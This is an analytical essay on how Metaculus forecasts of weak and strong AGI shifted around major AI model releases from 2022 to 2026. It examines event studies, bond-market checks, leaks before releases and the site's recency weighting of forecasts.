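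This exchange shows the risk of inferring causes from a forecast chart. A forecaster may leave an AGI date alone for months, reconsider it when a famous model comes out, and then update on everything learned in the meantime. The date moves in the week of the release, even though the release did little more than remind the forecaster to update. Greenblatt explained what had happened, but most Metaculus forecasters change their numbers without explanation.

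Expectations for GPT-5 were high enough that Metaculus hosted a question on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days that the model was AGI. The question drew 121 forecasters and resolved No.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the swing back

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Wiblin, writing in July 2026, calls it the key breakthrough behind the next change of mood. Over December, tens of thousands of programmers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found that it could work on a substantial project unsupervised. Karpathy, who had called agents slop in October, wrote two months later that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

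Wiblin had seen no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as learning on the job. He suggests that more training had simply made errors rarer, and in long tasks a small drop in the error rate makes success much more likely. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake about 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will do so about 61% of the time. The change would seem sudden to a user even if the model had improved steadily.

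The industry's mood had improved by Christmas, but the strong median on Metaculus had not returned to an earlier date. Wiblin's figure of November 2033 comes from an episode recorded more than two months after Opus 4.5, and the median was still in 2033 in February 2026. Wiblin later called the January episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because it explained a wave of pessimism that had already ended in the industry.

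In a February update, 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that experts were shortening their timelines again. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day early that month, and each company said its model had helped in its own development. 80,000 Hours warned that the excitement was probably an overreaction, as the calm of the previous October had probably been in the other direction. AI may have become useful enough for ordinary workplaces without improving any faster than before.

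Individual forecasters also changed their forecasts. FutureSearch found that everyone it tracked who updated between January and April 2026 had moved to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts for automated coding at the start of April. These forecasters use their own definitions and methods, so their changes can't substitute for a Metaculus value.

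### Three years earlier

Metaculus forecasters later shortened their timelines too. In a list of the site's AGI questions from some time between July and October 2026, the median date for strong AGI is 8 November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. That median is three years earlier than in late January and about eight months earlier than at the start of 2025, so forecasters had more than reversed their earlier shift to later dates.

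Several models came out between the two values, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. The dates don't show how much of the three-year drop to attribute to each model. But little of the drop had happened by February, which suggests that most of it was not an immediate reaction to Opus 4.5. Either forecasters waited for more reports from programmers, or later news changed their forecasts.

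Wiblin's own timelines shortened by much less, about one year over the first half of 2026, and he thought this fairly typical of people who follow AI closely. He gave five reasons:

- Useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research.
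- Mythos had put the best models' abilities about three months ahead of schedule.
- Long thinking time had turned out to be cheaper than he thought.

With the last reason, he withdraws part of his explanation for 2025. Redwood Research had found that the cost of using an AI to complete the tasks in METR's set stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger tasks. Ord's estimate also looked less reliable because it was based on little data about early models such as o1 and o3. If Metaculus forecasters had moved their dates later partly because of concern about cost, some of the move in 2026 corrected a mistake.

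The strong AGI median moved three years while Wiblin moved one, partly because forecasters put little probability on each year after 2030. Between the median and the upper quartile, they put about four percentage points on each year. Spreading the probability evenly, as before, implies that the chance of strong AGI by November 2033 rose from 50% to about 63%. Someone whose probability is concentrated in fewer years could also shift by about 13 percentage points and see their median move by only one year.

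The drop is still odd, because none of Wiblin's five reasons involves robots, and the strong question still includes the model car task. Forecasters may believe that AI that speeds up research will soon speed up robotics too. They may also treat the question as a general measure of AI progress and pay little attention to its wording. The median alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

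### A weak date that stays in September 2027

The weak median on the same Metaculus list is 3 September 2027. It was 27 September 2027 in late October 2025 and 2 October 2027 in November 2024, so the three values fall within 30 days of each other. Between the first and last of these forecasts, developers released o3, R1, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos.

The quartiles changed much more. In October 2025 the middle half of the forecast ran from April 2026 to May 2031, and on the later list from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The chance of weak AGI by November 2029 rose from about 64% to 75%, an 11-point gain that is close to the 13-point gain on the strong question. Forecasters became more confident that weak AGI would arrive this decade, but no more confident that it would arrive by September 2027.

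The tests themselves may explain why the near-term chance did not change. On the same list, forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, to reach 96.5% before 2027, so they plainly did not expect such puzzles to hold AI up for long. The more likely obstacles are *Montezuma's Revenge* and the loosely defined Turing test, and a better model does little to remove either.

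The list also shows that part of an old inconsistency remains. The median date for strong AGI is 38 months after the median for weak AGI, but forecasters expected superintelligence 28.1 months after weak AGI. They still seem to expect superintelligence before an AI can assemble the model car, though the mismatch is much smaller than in March 2023.

### GPT-6 Astra and the models of November 2026

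OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the Metaculus list could date from either July or October, so its values may come from before or after the release. If the list dates from October, the lower quartile of the weak AGI question means that a quarter of the probability was on days that had already passed without anyone announcing weak AGI. Old forecasts that nobody had updated could explain this, but a July date seems more likely. The values therefore probably reflect opinion before GPT-6 Astra rather than a response to it.

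Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. No dated Metaculus values are available from after these releases, so the latest medians for the two questions are 8 November 2030 and 3 September 2027. Commentary on the November models can't replace the missing values, since in the winter of 2025 the industry's mood turned at least a month before the strong median did.

Where several releases in the table below share a value, the change between the two dates is for all of them combined.

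| Release | Question | Date before | Date after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | Weak | About mid-2025 (24 March 2023) | 2 October 2027 (second half of November 2024) | Leong; casens |
| o1, September 2024 | Strong | About 2033 (24 March 2023) | July 2031 (start of 2025, after o3) | Leong; Wiblin |
| o3 and DeepSeek R1, December 2024 and January 2025 | Weak | 2 October 2027 (second half of November 2024) | 27 September 2027 (late October 2025, after GPT-5) | casens; casens |
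| o3 and DeepSeek R1, December 2024 and January 2025 | Strong | No value from the months before | July 2031 (start of 2025, possibly before R1) | Wiblin |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Weak | 2 October 2027 (second half of November 2024) | 27 September 2027 (late October 2025) | casens; casens |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Strong | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 (late January 2026, after Opus 4.5) | Wiblin |
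| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Weak | 27 September 2027 (late October 2025) | 3 September 2027 (July to October 2026) | casens; Metaculus |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Strong | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 (late January 2026) | Wiblin |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Weak | 27 September 2027 (late October 2025) | 3 September 2027 (July to October 2026) | casens; Metaculus |
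| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Strong | 2033 (February 2026) | 8 November 2030 (July to October 2026) | 80,000 Hours; Metaculus |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Weak | 3 September 2027 (July to October 2026, probably before release) | No dated value | Metaculus |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Strong | 8 November 2030 (July to October 2026, probably before release) | No dated value | Metaculus |
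| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Weak | 3 September 2027 (July to October 2026) | No dated value | Metaculus |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Strong | 8 November 2030 (July to October 2026) | No dated value | Metaculus |

The rows for Opus 4.5 show that a before-and-after comparison can mislead when the two values are far apart in time. The strong median date is 28 months later in the second value than in the first, although Wiblin credits this release with starting the swing back to short timelines. Most of that shift probably happened before Opus 4.5 existed.

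Forecasters cut the expected wait by a larger share in 2026 than they had on the strong question in April 2022, but more slowly. In April 2022, they cut it by about a third within a few weeks. Between late January 2026 and the later Metaculus list, a period of five to nine months, they cut it by almost half, from nearly eight years to a little over four.

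## What thirty releases show on average

We know many of the medians quoted so far only because somebody wrote them down, and people are more likely to write down a forecast that has just jumped, so single episodes are a poor guide to what usually happens. Many observers believe that releases move AGI forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, write that prediction market forecasts often shift quickly to shorter timelines after a major release.

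Andrews and Farboodi provide a better test because they use a daily series of the strong AGI median and a list of 30 release dates chosen by a fixed rule. In the July 2026 version of their paper, the median date moved later around 13 releases, almost as often as it moved earlier (17).

### How an event study works

An event study compares how a series of numbers changes around many events of the same kind with how it changes on other dates. One event is rarely enough, because other news arrives in the same weeks. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Over many events, unrelated news should push the series up about as often as down, so its influence on the average shrinks. This reasoning fails if the unrelated news regularly coincides with the events.

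Researchers start by choosing events without looking at the outcome, because picking the releases that everyone remembers would tend to favor those that moved forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi took major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four companies were the most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The list runs from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. It has 31 models but 30 dates, because GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day.

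Even a fixed rule leaves room for judgement. The list includes Claude Opus 4.1 and o3-mini but not the full o3 or Claude Opus 4.5, which Wiblin credits with the change of mood in the winter of 2025. Some dates are also debatable. Andrews and Farboodi dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024 in a September 2025 version of the paper and to 15 May in the July 2026 version. The windows around those two dates do not overlap, so the same model could count as good news under one date and bad news under the other.

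Andrews and Farboodi compare the strong median 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it, a window of about six weeks. They start before the release because news of a model can leak, and continue for three weeks afterwards because forecasters take time to react. A longer window would catch more slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

#### Overlapping windows

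Because 16 of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, many windows overlap. For example, 26 February 2025 was two days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and one day before GPT-4.5 did. A simple average would count that day's change in full for both models.

Björkegren deals with this problem by using a regression, and Andrews and Farboodi adopt the same approach for bond yields. The regression treats each day's change as a sum of contributions from all the releases whose windows include that day:

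Δy(t) = Σ α(t − τ) + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the change on day t, and the sum runs over every release date τ whose window includes that day. The term α(t − τ) is the typical effect of a release t − τ days from its date, and ε(t) is everything else. Adding the α values across the window gives the total effect of a typical release.

Suppose every release lowers a series by 3 on the day and by a further 1 the next day, and that companies release one model on Monday and another on Tuesday. The series falls by 3 on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday. Adding up the two days for each model gives a fall of 7 for the first and 5 for the second, an average of 6. The regression recovers the correct figure of 4, but it assumes that every release has the same effect and that effects add up. This is doubtful, since one release may be a success and the next a disappointment.

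Andrews and Farboodi use the regression only for financial series. They sort the releases into groups of 17 and 13 by subtracting one Metaculus median from another, so the count does not correct for overlapping windows.

#### Placebo dates

The last step is to check how often ordinary dates would give an equally large result. For bond yields, Andrews and Farboodi pick random trading days as placebo release dates, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real list. They draw 5,000 such sets and repeat the calculation on each. If only 2% of the random sets produce a fall as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

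This comparison assumes that companies choose release dates more or less at random within a year. If one company's launch prompts its rivals to hurry theirs, the real dates will cluster more than random ones would. Andrews and Farboodi therefore run a second test that keeps the release dates as they are and shifts the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test preserves the clustering, but it needs so much data after the last release that they must drop every release after 7 July 2025.

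### Seventeen earlier, thirteen later

A sign test measures how surprising the split is. If each release were equally likely to move the median earlier or later, the chance of 17 or more earlier moves out of 30 would be about 29%, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 58%. Passing the usual 5% threshold for a two-sided test would have required at least 21 earlier moves.

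So the count provides no real evidence that releases tend to bring the strong date forward, but 30 releases are too few to rule out such a tendency. Even if the true share of earlier moves were 70%, a sample of 30 would contain fewer than 21 earlier moves about four times in ten.

Overlap between the windows weakens the evidence further. The sign test treats the 30 windows as independent coin tosses, but some cover nearly the same days. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so their windows differ by only one day at each end and the two dates almost always get the same label. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are also a day apart. Merging overlapping windows leaves about 11 separate periods, the largest of which contains eight release dates between January and May 2025. A similar majority among 11 independent tosses would be six to five, and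 a fair coin gives at least six heads half the time. The 30 windows provide as much information as somewhere between 11 and 30 independent tosses.

A count also ignores the size of each change. If 17 releases each brought the date forward by a month and 13 each pushed it back by six months, the count would favour earlier dates even though the date ended up more than five years later. The largest actual changes probably came early. The strong median fell from 2040 at the end of October 2022 to about 2033 in late March 2023, when only three of the 30 releases had happened: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and GPT-4. It was still in 2033 at the start of 2026, after the other 27. The average change would therefore depend heavily on those first three releases.

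A fair coin is also not quite the right comparison, because a forecaster who learns nothing from a release should still move the median later. Each week that passes without AGI rules out some of the earliest possible dates. If the forecaster has spread the probability evenly over the coming years, the median should move by half the time that has passed, or about three weeks over a six-week window. Some of the 13 releases counted as bad news may therefore have taught forecasters nothing. The 17 moves to an earlier date are slightly more impressive than they look, because they went against this drift.

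### The 2023–24 sample

The September 2025 version of the paper has a stronger result, but for a different question. Andrews and Farboodi studied releases in 2023 and 2024 by five companies, the same four plus DeepSeek, and had 15 dates with a complete window. They calculated the median change in the weak AGI forecast around these releases and compared it with placebo dates. They drew the placebo dates only from days when the bond market was open, because the companies had released no models on weekends or holidays.

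The forecast date on the weak question moved earlier around the typical release, by more than chance would readily explain. This held for the lower quartile and the median, but the result for the upper quartile was borderline. The date on the strong question showed no clear change and, if anything, moved later.

MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article based on interviews with the two economists, mentions only the weak question. It quotes Andrews as saying that model releases "give people hope that artificial general intelligence is coming closer". That fairly describes the weak forecast, but it would mislead readers who think of the strong question as "the AGI forecast", because the economists' study found no such shift on that question.

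Andrews and Farboodi suggested that forecasters saw the new models as progress toward weak AGI but thought full AGI needed more fundamental advances. The model car requirement is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference, since none of these releases was a robot.

#### What happened between releases

The September 2025 paper puts the two medians at the end of 2024 at March 2027 for weak AGI and August 2033 for strong AGI. In March 2023, just after GPT-4, the weak AGI median was between mid-2025 and January 2026. It moved more than a year later over this period, even though the typical release brought it forward. The date probably moved later between releases, as it should when time passes without weak AGI, and new models only partly offset this. A few unusually disappointing releases could have had the same effect, because extremes barely affect the median change across releases.

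In November 2024, the weak median was in the autumn of 2027. By the end of December, forecasters had brought it forward by about seven months, to March 2027. OpenAI released the full version of o1 and announced o3 during those roughly six weeks. Forecasters later moved the date back, and by October 2025 the median was again in the autumn of 2027.

The strong median is harder to reconcile with other accounts. Wiblin gives July 2031 for "the start of 2025", about two years earlier than the August 2033 that Andrews and Farboodi report for the end of 2024. Either the median fell very quickly in the new year, or one of the figures is wrong or comes from a different version of the forecast. If August 2033 is right, the low from which the median rose in 2025 lasted months at most, and the median moved only about three months from one winter to the next.

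#### The missing placebo test

In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi run placebo tests on financial data, but not on the Metaculus changes around the 30 dates. A simple test would be to draw one random date from the last weeks of 2022, six from 2023, seven from 2024 and 16 from 2025, count how often the strong median moved earlier around them, and repeat this thousands of times. This would account for the overlaps, the passing of time and any general trend. If random sets of dates also produced about 17 earlier moves, releases would have no visible effect on the direction of the forecast. Without that comparison, the best available guide is the earlier paper's finding of no clear change on the strong question, although it covers only two years.

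### The human-level-by-2040 question

To check whether the 13 "bad news" releases were bad news about AI in general, Andrews and Farboodi measured the probability on the human-level-by-2040 question over the same windows. They also considered other Metaculus questions, including the one on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, but in June 2026 that question had only 344 participants. The strong AGI question had more than 1,900, and the human-level-by-2040 question had even more.

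| Strong AGI median around the release | Dates | Probability rose | Probability fell | No change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved earlier | 17 | 7 | 1 | 9 | +1.3 points |
| Moved later | 13 | 3 | 1 | 9 | +0.5 points |

In total, the probability rose around the time of ten releases and fell around the time of two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time (two-sided sign test), so the direction looks less like luck here.

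However, the two averages come almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023, which account for only seven of the 30 dates. By the autumn of 2023 the probability was consistently above 95%, which explains most of the 18 windows without a change. The probability was also climbing steeply after ChatGPT came out, so random dates from the same months might have shown a rise too. Andrews and Farboodi, who call the evidence suggestive, do not report a placebo test for this question either.

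The strong question, which involves a model car, could give a release a misleading label. The bond results were similar when Andrews and Farboodi instead sorted the releases by changes in the upper or lower quartile of the strong forecast.

### A check against the bond market

If the Metaculus changes were just noise, sorting releases by them would group the releases at random, and other measures of opinion should look much the same in both groups. Bond yields are one way to check this. A yield is the annual return investors get from lending, here to the US government, and long-term yields depend partly on what investors expect of the economy decades ahead.

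Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around releases, and that the fall was concentrated around the 17 for which the AGI date moved earlier. Over windows of 15 trading days either side, fewer than 1% of placebo sets gave a result as extreme, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Around the other 13 releases, yields did nothing unusual. (The direction is a puzzle in itself. In the simplest economic models, people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so good news about AI progress should raise yields.)

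The releases with the largest shifts toward earlier AGI also tended to have the largest falls in 20-year Treasury yields. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the AGI date moved and again by how far yields moved, then measured how well the two orders agreed. With 15-day windows, the rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation.

With windows of 30 trading days, the correlation dropped to 0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Longer windows may take in more unrelated news that moves yields, or the shorter-window result may have been partly luck. The test for the correlation shuffles the 30 dates as if they were independent, but neighbouring windows share most of the same bond and forecast changes. With only 11 independent observations, the shorter-window correlation of 0.59 would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold of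 about 0.62.

A few dates could also strongly affect the results. The forecast date for strong AGI moved earlier around GPT-4's release, while a banking crisis was disturbing the bond market. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis of yields, leaving out one date at a time, and found similar results. When they left out two or three dates at a time, yields still fell around good-news releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

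#### Open and closed models

Björkegren's results give less support to the idea that bonds and Metaculus respond to the same news. The study covers 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025. Developers kept 24 of them closed and published the weights, the numbers that define a trained model, for the other 23, so that anyone could download and run them. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

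On Metaculus, the strong median shifted in similar ways around open and closed releases. Björkegren also sorted all the models by whether the forecast AGI date had moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful difference in yields between the two groups. If investors and forecasters were reacting to the same information about AI progress, it is hard to see why the bond market would reverse direction for open releases when Metaculus forecasts did not.

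The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because all the flagship models on Andrews and Farboodi's list are closed. For closed models alone, Björkegren also estimated a larger fall in yields when the AGI date moved earlier, though the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models are open, their pattern weakened but remained.

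The bond evidence therefore modestly supports the view that Metaculus changes around closed releases are more than noise. It can't show that the releases caused the changes, because both series might be responding to a third factor, such as a general change in sentiment toward technology companies. The results for open models also suggest that yields depend on more than the pace of AI.

### Leaks before a release

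An event study works best when no information about the event gets out beforehand, which is rarely true of AI releases. The testing organisation METR had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and government institutes in the United States and Britain evaluated o1 before its release. Some writers also get early access. According to Björkegren, news about how good GPT-5 would be had been coming out gradually for months before its release.

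The data are consistent with leaks. In the July 2026 analysis, bond yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release. In the 2023–24 sample, the lower quartile of the weak AGI forecast also moved well before release day, while the median and upper quartile moved later. The forecasters with the shortest timelines may have been following rumours more closely than the rest.

Andrews and Farboodi point out that news leaking before the window opens will make the measured effect too small. On Metaculus, leaks could also reverse its sign. Suppose rumours of a remarkable model lead forecasters to bring their AGI date forward by a year over the spring. The model released in August is good but less remarkable than hoped, so they push the date back by four months. The model has made them expect AGI eight months sooner overall, but an event study covering only the weeks around the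 release would show a four-month delay.

An event study measures how far a release differed from what people already expected, which can be quite different from how important the model was. Forecasters who follow AI closely may expect a better model every few months. If their expectations are about right, they should be disappointed roughly as often as they are impressed, and one would see a split like 17 to 13 even if every model had been a large advance on the last.

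### Forecasters who react late

Slow reactions cause the opposite problem, because part of the change comes after the window has closed. Researchers who study share prices can use very short windows. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 major releases over periods of two to six trading days. But even financial markets can react late. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a response to R1 that came only after the first analyses and usage figures appeared, and an almost immediate response to Kimi K3, a later Chinese model. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares plunged a week later.

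Metaculus forecasters can take much longer to respond. A three-week window after the release would have caught much of the response in April 2022 but probably very little of any response to Claude Opus 4.5, since the strong median was still in 2033 more than two months later.

Lengthening the window to include slow forecasters would usually bring in the next model release as well, because in 2025 the four companies on Andrews and Farboodi's list had a new release date every 23 days on average.

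## How Metaculus weights old and new forecasts

On a question that has been open for six years, many forecasts are likely to be stale, meaning that the forecasters have not revisited them since something important happened. Metaculus deals with this mainly by recency weighting, which gives newer forecasts more weight in the community prediction. As a result, the predicted date for AGI can shift within days of a release, but a few dozen people can also move it by years, even on a question with almost 2,000 forecasters.

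### The formula

Metaculus calculates the community prediction in four steps:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person. Someone who has updated 20 times counts once.
2. Number these forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest).
3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
4. Combine the weighted forecasts and display the median.

The site leaves out bots' forecasts unless a user asks for them. Its rule of thumb is that about √N people need to forecast or update to change the result substantially. Forum users quoted this rule in April 2022, and there is no sign that the formula has changed since.

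The last step depends on the type of question. On a yes-or-no question, the site takes the weighted median of the probabilities. On a date question, it pools everyone's distributions into one curve and displays the date at which that curve reaches 50%. This date is roughly the median of everyone's individual dates, but pooling makes it move more smoothly.

It also means the site has much more information than the headline figure shows. *Metaculus and medians* gives an example from 2022, when 203 people forecast the number of monkeypox infections that year. The displayed median was about 248,000, but the same pooled curve gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million, and its mean was about seven times the median.

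#### How quickly the weights fall

The newest forecast has the largest weight. With N forecasters, the weight of a forecast k places behind it is smaller by a factor of e^(√N − √(N − k)), which is roughly e^(k/(2√N)) when k is small compared with N. With 1,900 forecasters, the weight halves about every 60 places. The table shows how this concentrates influence in the newest forecasts.

| Forecasters (N) | Newest √N forecasts | Share of weight they hold | Newest forecasts needed for half the weight |
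|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 45% | 5 |
| 298 | 17 | 41% | 22 |
| 1,900 | 44 | 41% | 59 |

The first two rows are about the size of the weak AGI question in early 2020 and at the start of April 2022, and the third is about the size of the strong AGI question in 2026. As a question grows, it takes more people to control half the weight, but their share of the crowd falls from a quarter to about 3%.

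Of 1,900 forecasts, the newest 200 hold about 91% of the weight, while the oldest 950 together hold about two millionths. The displayed date would barely change if those 950 were all withdrawn. With this weighting, 1,900 forecasts produce a date about as noisy as one from 170 equally weighted forecasts, so the forecaster count on the page makes the AGI date look steadier than it is.

The formula weights forecasts by their order, regardless of their dates. If nobody has forecast on a question for a year, the newest forecast is a year old and still has the largest weight. But if 60 people forecast on the day of a release, the forecast that was newest the day before loses half its weight within a day.

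### Sixty forecasts out of 1,900

Around the end of October 2025, Metaculus's page for the weak question also displayed the forecast for strong AGI. Its median was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. (This value helps to fill a gap in the record for 2025. It puts about 23 of that period's 28 months of lengthening before the release of Claude Opus 4.5.)

Suppose that 1,840 people have forecasts matching this curve, with the probability spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median. A company then releases an impressive model, and 60 people enter forecasts with a median of June 2029. The other 1,840 do nothing. The newest 60 forecasts hold 51% of the weight, so the pooled chances are as follows:

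| Chance of strong AGI by | 1,840 older forecasts | 60 new forecasts | Pooled, with recency weighting | Pooled, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2029 | 29% | 50% | 39% | 29% |
| June 2030 | 34% | 66% | 50% | 35% |
| June 2033 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 51% |

The displayed median moves from June 2033 to June 2030. With equal weights, it would move only to about April 2033, because the 60 new forecasts would have 3% of the weight instead of 51%. Moving the equal-weighted median to June 2030 would take about 950 new forecasts like these.

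The better of the two dates depends on what the 1,840 people would forecast if they came back. If the new model would persuade all of them as it persuaded the 60, the crowd's real median is June 2029. The weighted date is then one year too late, and the equal-weighted date is almost four years too late because it gives equal weight to forecasts that nobody still believes. If the 1,840 have already seen the model and would not change their forecasts, the equal-weighted date is right, and the weighted date, which is the one displayed, is nearly three years too early.

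The second case may be fairly common. Forecasters who are surprised by a release have a reason to visit the site and enter a new number, while those who aren't surprised have nothing to change and may not bother. Recency weighting then gives the new forecasts almost full weight and gradually reduces the weight of the older ones, so the displayed date can overstate how much the release changed opinion. The same thing happens in the other direction after a disappointing release.

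### The dispute of April 2022

In April 2022, forum users argued about whether this system updated quickly enough for a lack of change to be informative. A post about the latest AI announcements had argued for short timelines. A reader pointed out that Metaculus forecasts had hardly changed in the previous few weeks, which seemed to count against the post. Its writer replied that the aggregate was a moving average of experts' forecasts and might take months to update because the question was so popular.

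Another commenter answered with the √N rule. The weak question had 298 forecasters, so about 17 or 18 new forecasts should be enough to change the median substantially, and that many usually arrived within a few days. Almost that many had come in over the past week, and the median had moved from 2043 to 2039.

The size of that move is plausible. Seventeen new forecasts would hold about 41% of the weight. If the pooled curve had about two percentage points of probability in each year around 2040, as it did later that month, a four-year shift would equal about eight points. To cause that shift, the new forecasts would have needed to put the chance of weak AGI by 2039 about 20 points higher than the older ones did. That is a large difference, but not an extraordinary one after three major results in nine days.

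A third commenter thought the forecasts were useful as a rough guide, but far too inefficient for a lack of movement to mean much. In an efficient market, anyone who sees that the price doesn't reflect some news can make money by correcting it. On Metaculus that person gets one vote, with no extra weight for a good track record or a willingness to bet. The commenter saw little sign of effort on the question, which had received three comments in a month, and described the site as basically a poll of people trying to score well.

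An AI professor suggested another possible reason for a small reaction, that people who had been forecasting progress might already have expected results like these. The forecast on the question was a more than 10% chance of weak AGI before spring 2025, which the professor considered extraordinarily aggressive by conventional standards.

The rest of that month's drop soon showed that a popular question did not need months to update, which settled one part of the argument. But the √N rule only gives the number of forecasts needed, and those forecasts may never arrive. The third commenter was therefore right that a flat line is weak evidence. It can mean that forecasters judged the news unimportant, or that few of them have visited the page.

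The same ambiguity affects the winter of 2025. The strong median stayed in 2033 after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, but changing it substantially would have taken about 44 new forecasts. The lack of movement would be good evidence that the model had not impressed forecasters if hundreds of them had forecast in the two months after the release, but very weak evidence if only a dozen had.

### Do newer forecasts deserve more weight?

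The usual argument for recency weighting is that later forecasters know more. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, turn this into a simple model. Suppose that an important event occasionally makes all earlier forecasts obsolete. The best aggregate would use only the forecasts made since the last such event. Because nobody knows exactly when that was, each forecast should get a weight equal to the probability that the last event came before it. If the probability of an event between any two consecutive forecasts is p, each forecast's weight is 1 − p times that of the next one.

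Hassoun and colleagues tested methods on 650 Metaculus questions. They found that assuming one such event for every ten forecasts generally gave close to the best Brier scores. At that rate, the newest seven forecasts hold half the weight, however many there are in total. Metaculus's formula discounts old forecasts more slowly. On a question with 1,900 forecasts, the newest 59 hold half the weight. The exact rate made little difference unless it was so high that almost nothing but the last few forecasts counted.

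Their own method, kairosis, also looks for the events in the forecasts themselves. For each possible moment, it sorts the forecasts made before and after into five probability bands and checks whether the two sets look different. On one question, whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, there was a burst of forecasting in early August 2017, and the forecasts shifted upwards. Kairosis gave weights of at least 0.8 to forecasts made after the burst and less than 0.25 to earlier ones. It did better overall than the standard methods, including exponential discounting and using only the newest 20% of forecasts.

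Metaculus's formula has no such step. It discounts forecasts at the same rate whether 60 people responded to a breakthrough or 60 people happened to forecast during a quiet month. Kairosis would handle a real breakthrough better, but it has a weakness that matters for AGI questions. The data Hassoun and colleagues used do not identify individual forecasters, so a sudden arrival of people with different opinions would look the same as a reaction to news.

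More direct evidence on Metaculus's own weights comes from a forum user who compared several ways of combining forecasts on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions. Recency weighting beat equal weighting, and weighting people by their past accuracy did better still. The choice of weights mattered much more than the choice between a median and some other average.

The Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate based on forecasters' track records, was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, their Brier scores were 0.107 and 0.108, respectively. Metaculus has treated the Metaculus Prediction as obsolete since November 2024.

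All these tests used resolved questions, and half of the 850 had about 78 forecasters or fewer. Newer forecasts on such questions are better partly because more evidence is available as the outcome gets closer. Someone who forecasts an election the day before the vote has seen polls that did not exist a month earlier. Weak and strong AGI may still be years away, so a forecast from this week has much less of an advantage over one from last month.

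A new forecast has a large advantage over one from 2020, whose author had not seen ChatGPT. The evidence therefore gives good reason to discount the oldest forecasts on the AGI questions, but much less reason to give half the weight to the newest 59 of 1,900, particularly if most of them were made in the same week of excitement.

### Reaffirming and expiry

Metaculus also tries to reduce the number of stale forecasts by letting forecasters reaffirm an old forecast, which enters the same numbers again with the current date. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button for this and explained how users can find their oldest forecasts.

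Reaffirming lets people who are unmoved by a release count as much as those who are excited by it. In the example with 1,900 forecasters, suppose 60 of the silent majority return a week later and reaffirm. They now hold 51% of the weight, and the 60 excited forecasters drop to 25%. The median moves from June 2030 to about the end of 2031, which reverses about half of the original jump, although nobody has changed their mind since. If the two groups had visited in the opposite order, the final median would have been June 2030.

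Forecasters can also withdraw their forecasts. Metaculus gives the example of three people whose forecasts are 80%, 60% and 20%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50%, even though the other two haven't changed their forecasts. The chart keeps the old values for earlier days.

Metaculus now also withdraws forecasts automatically, partly to reduce the influence of stale ones. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, and the site sends a reminder first. Users can change the percentage in their account settings, and those who submit forecasts through the API can set an expiry date for each one. The site's FAQ gives no start date for automatic withdrawal.

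Automatic lapsing can hardly have affected the weak AGI median, whenever it began. That question opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime, which here is 18 years, so even the first forecasts will not lapse until 2038. A user who wanted a forecast to lapse after one year would have to lower the setting to about 0.6%, and at that setting a forecast on a one-year question would last only two days.

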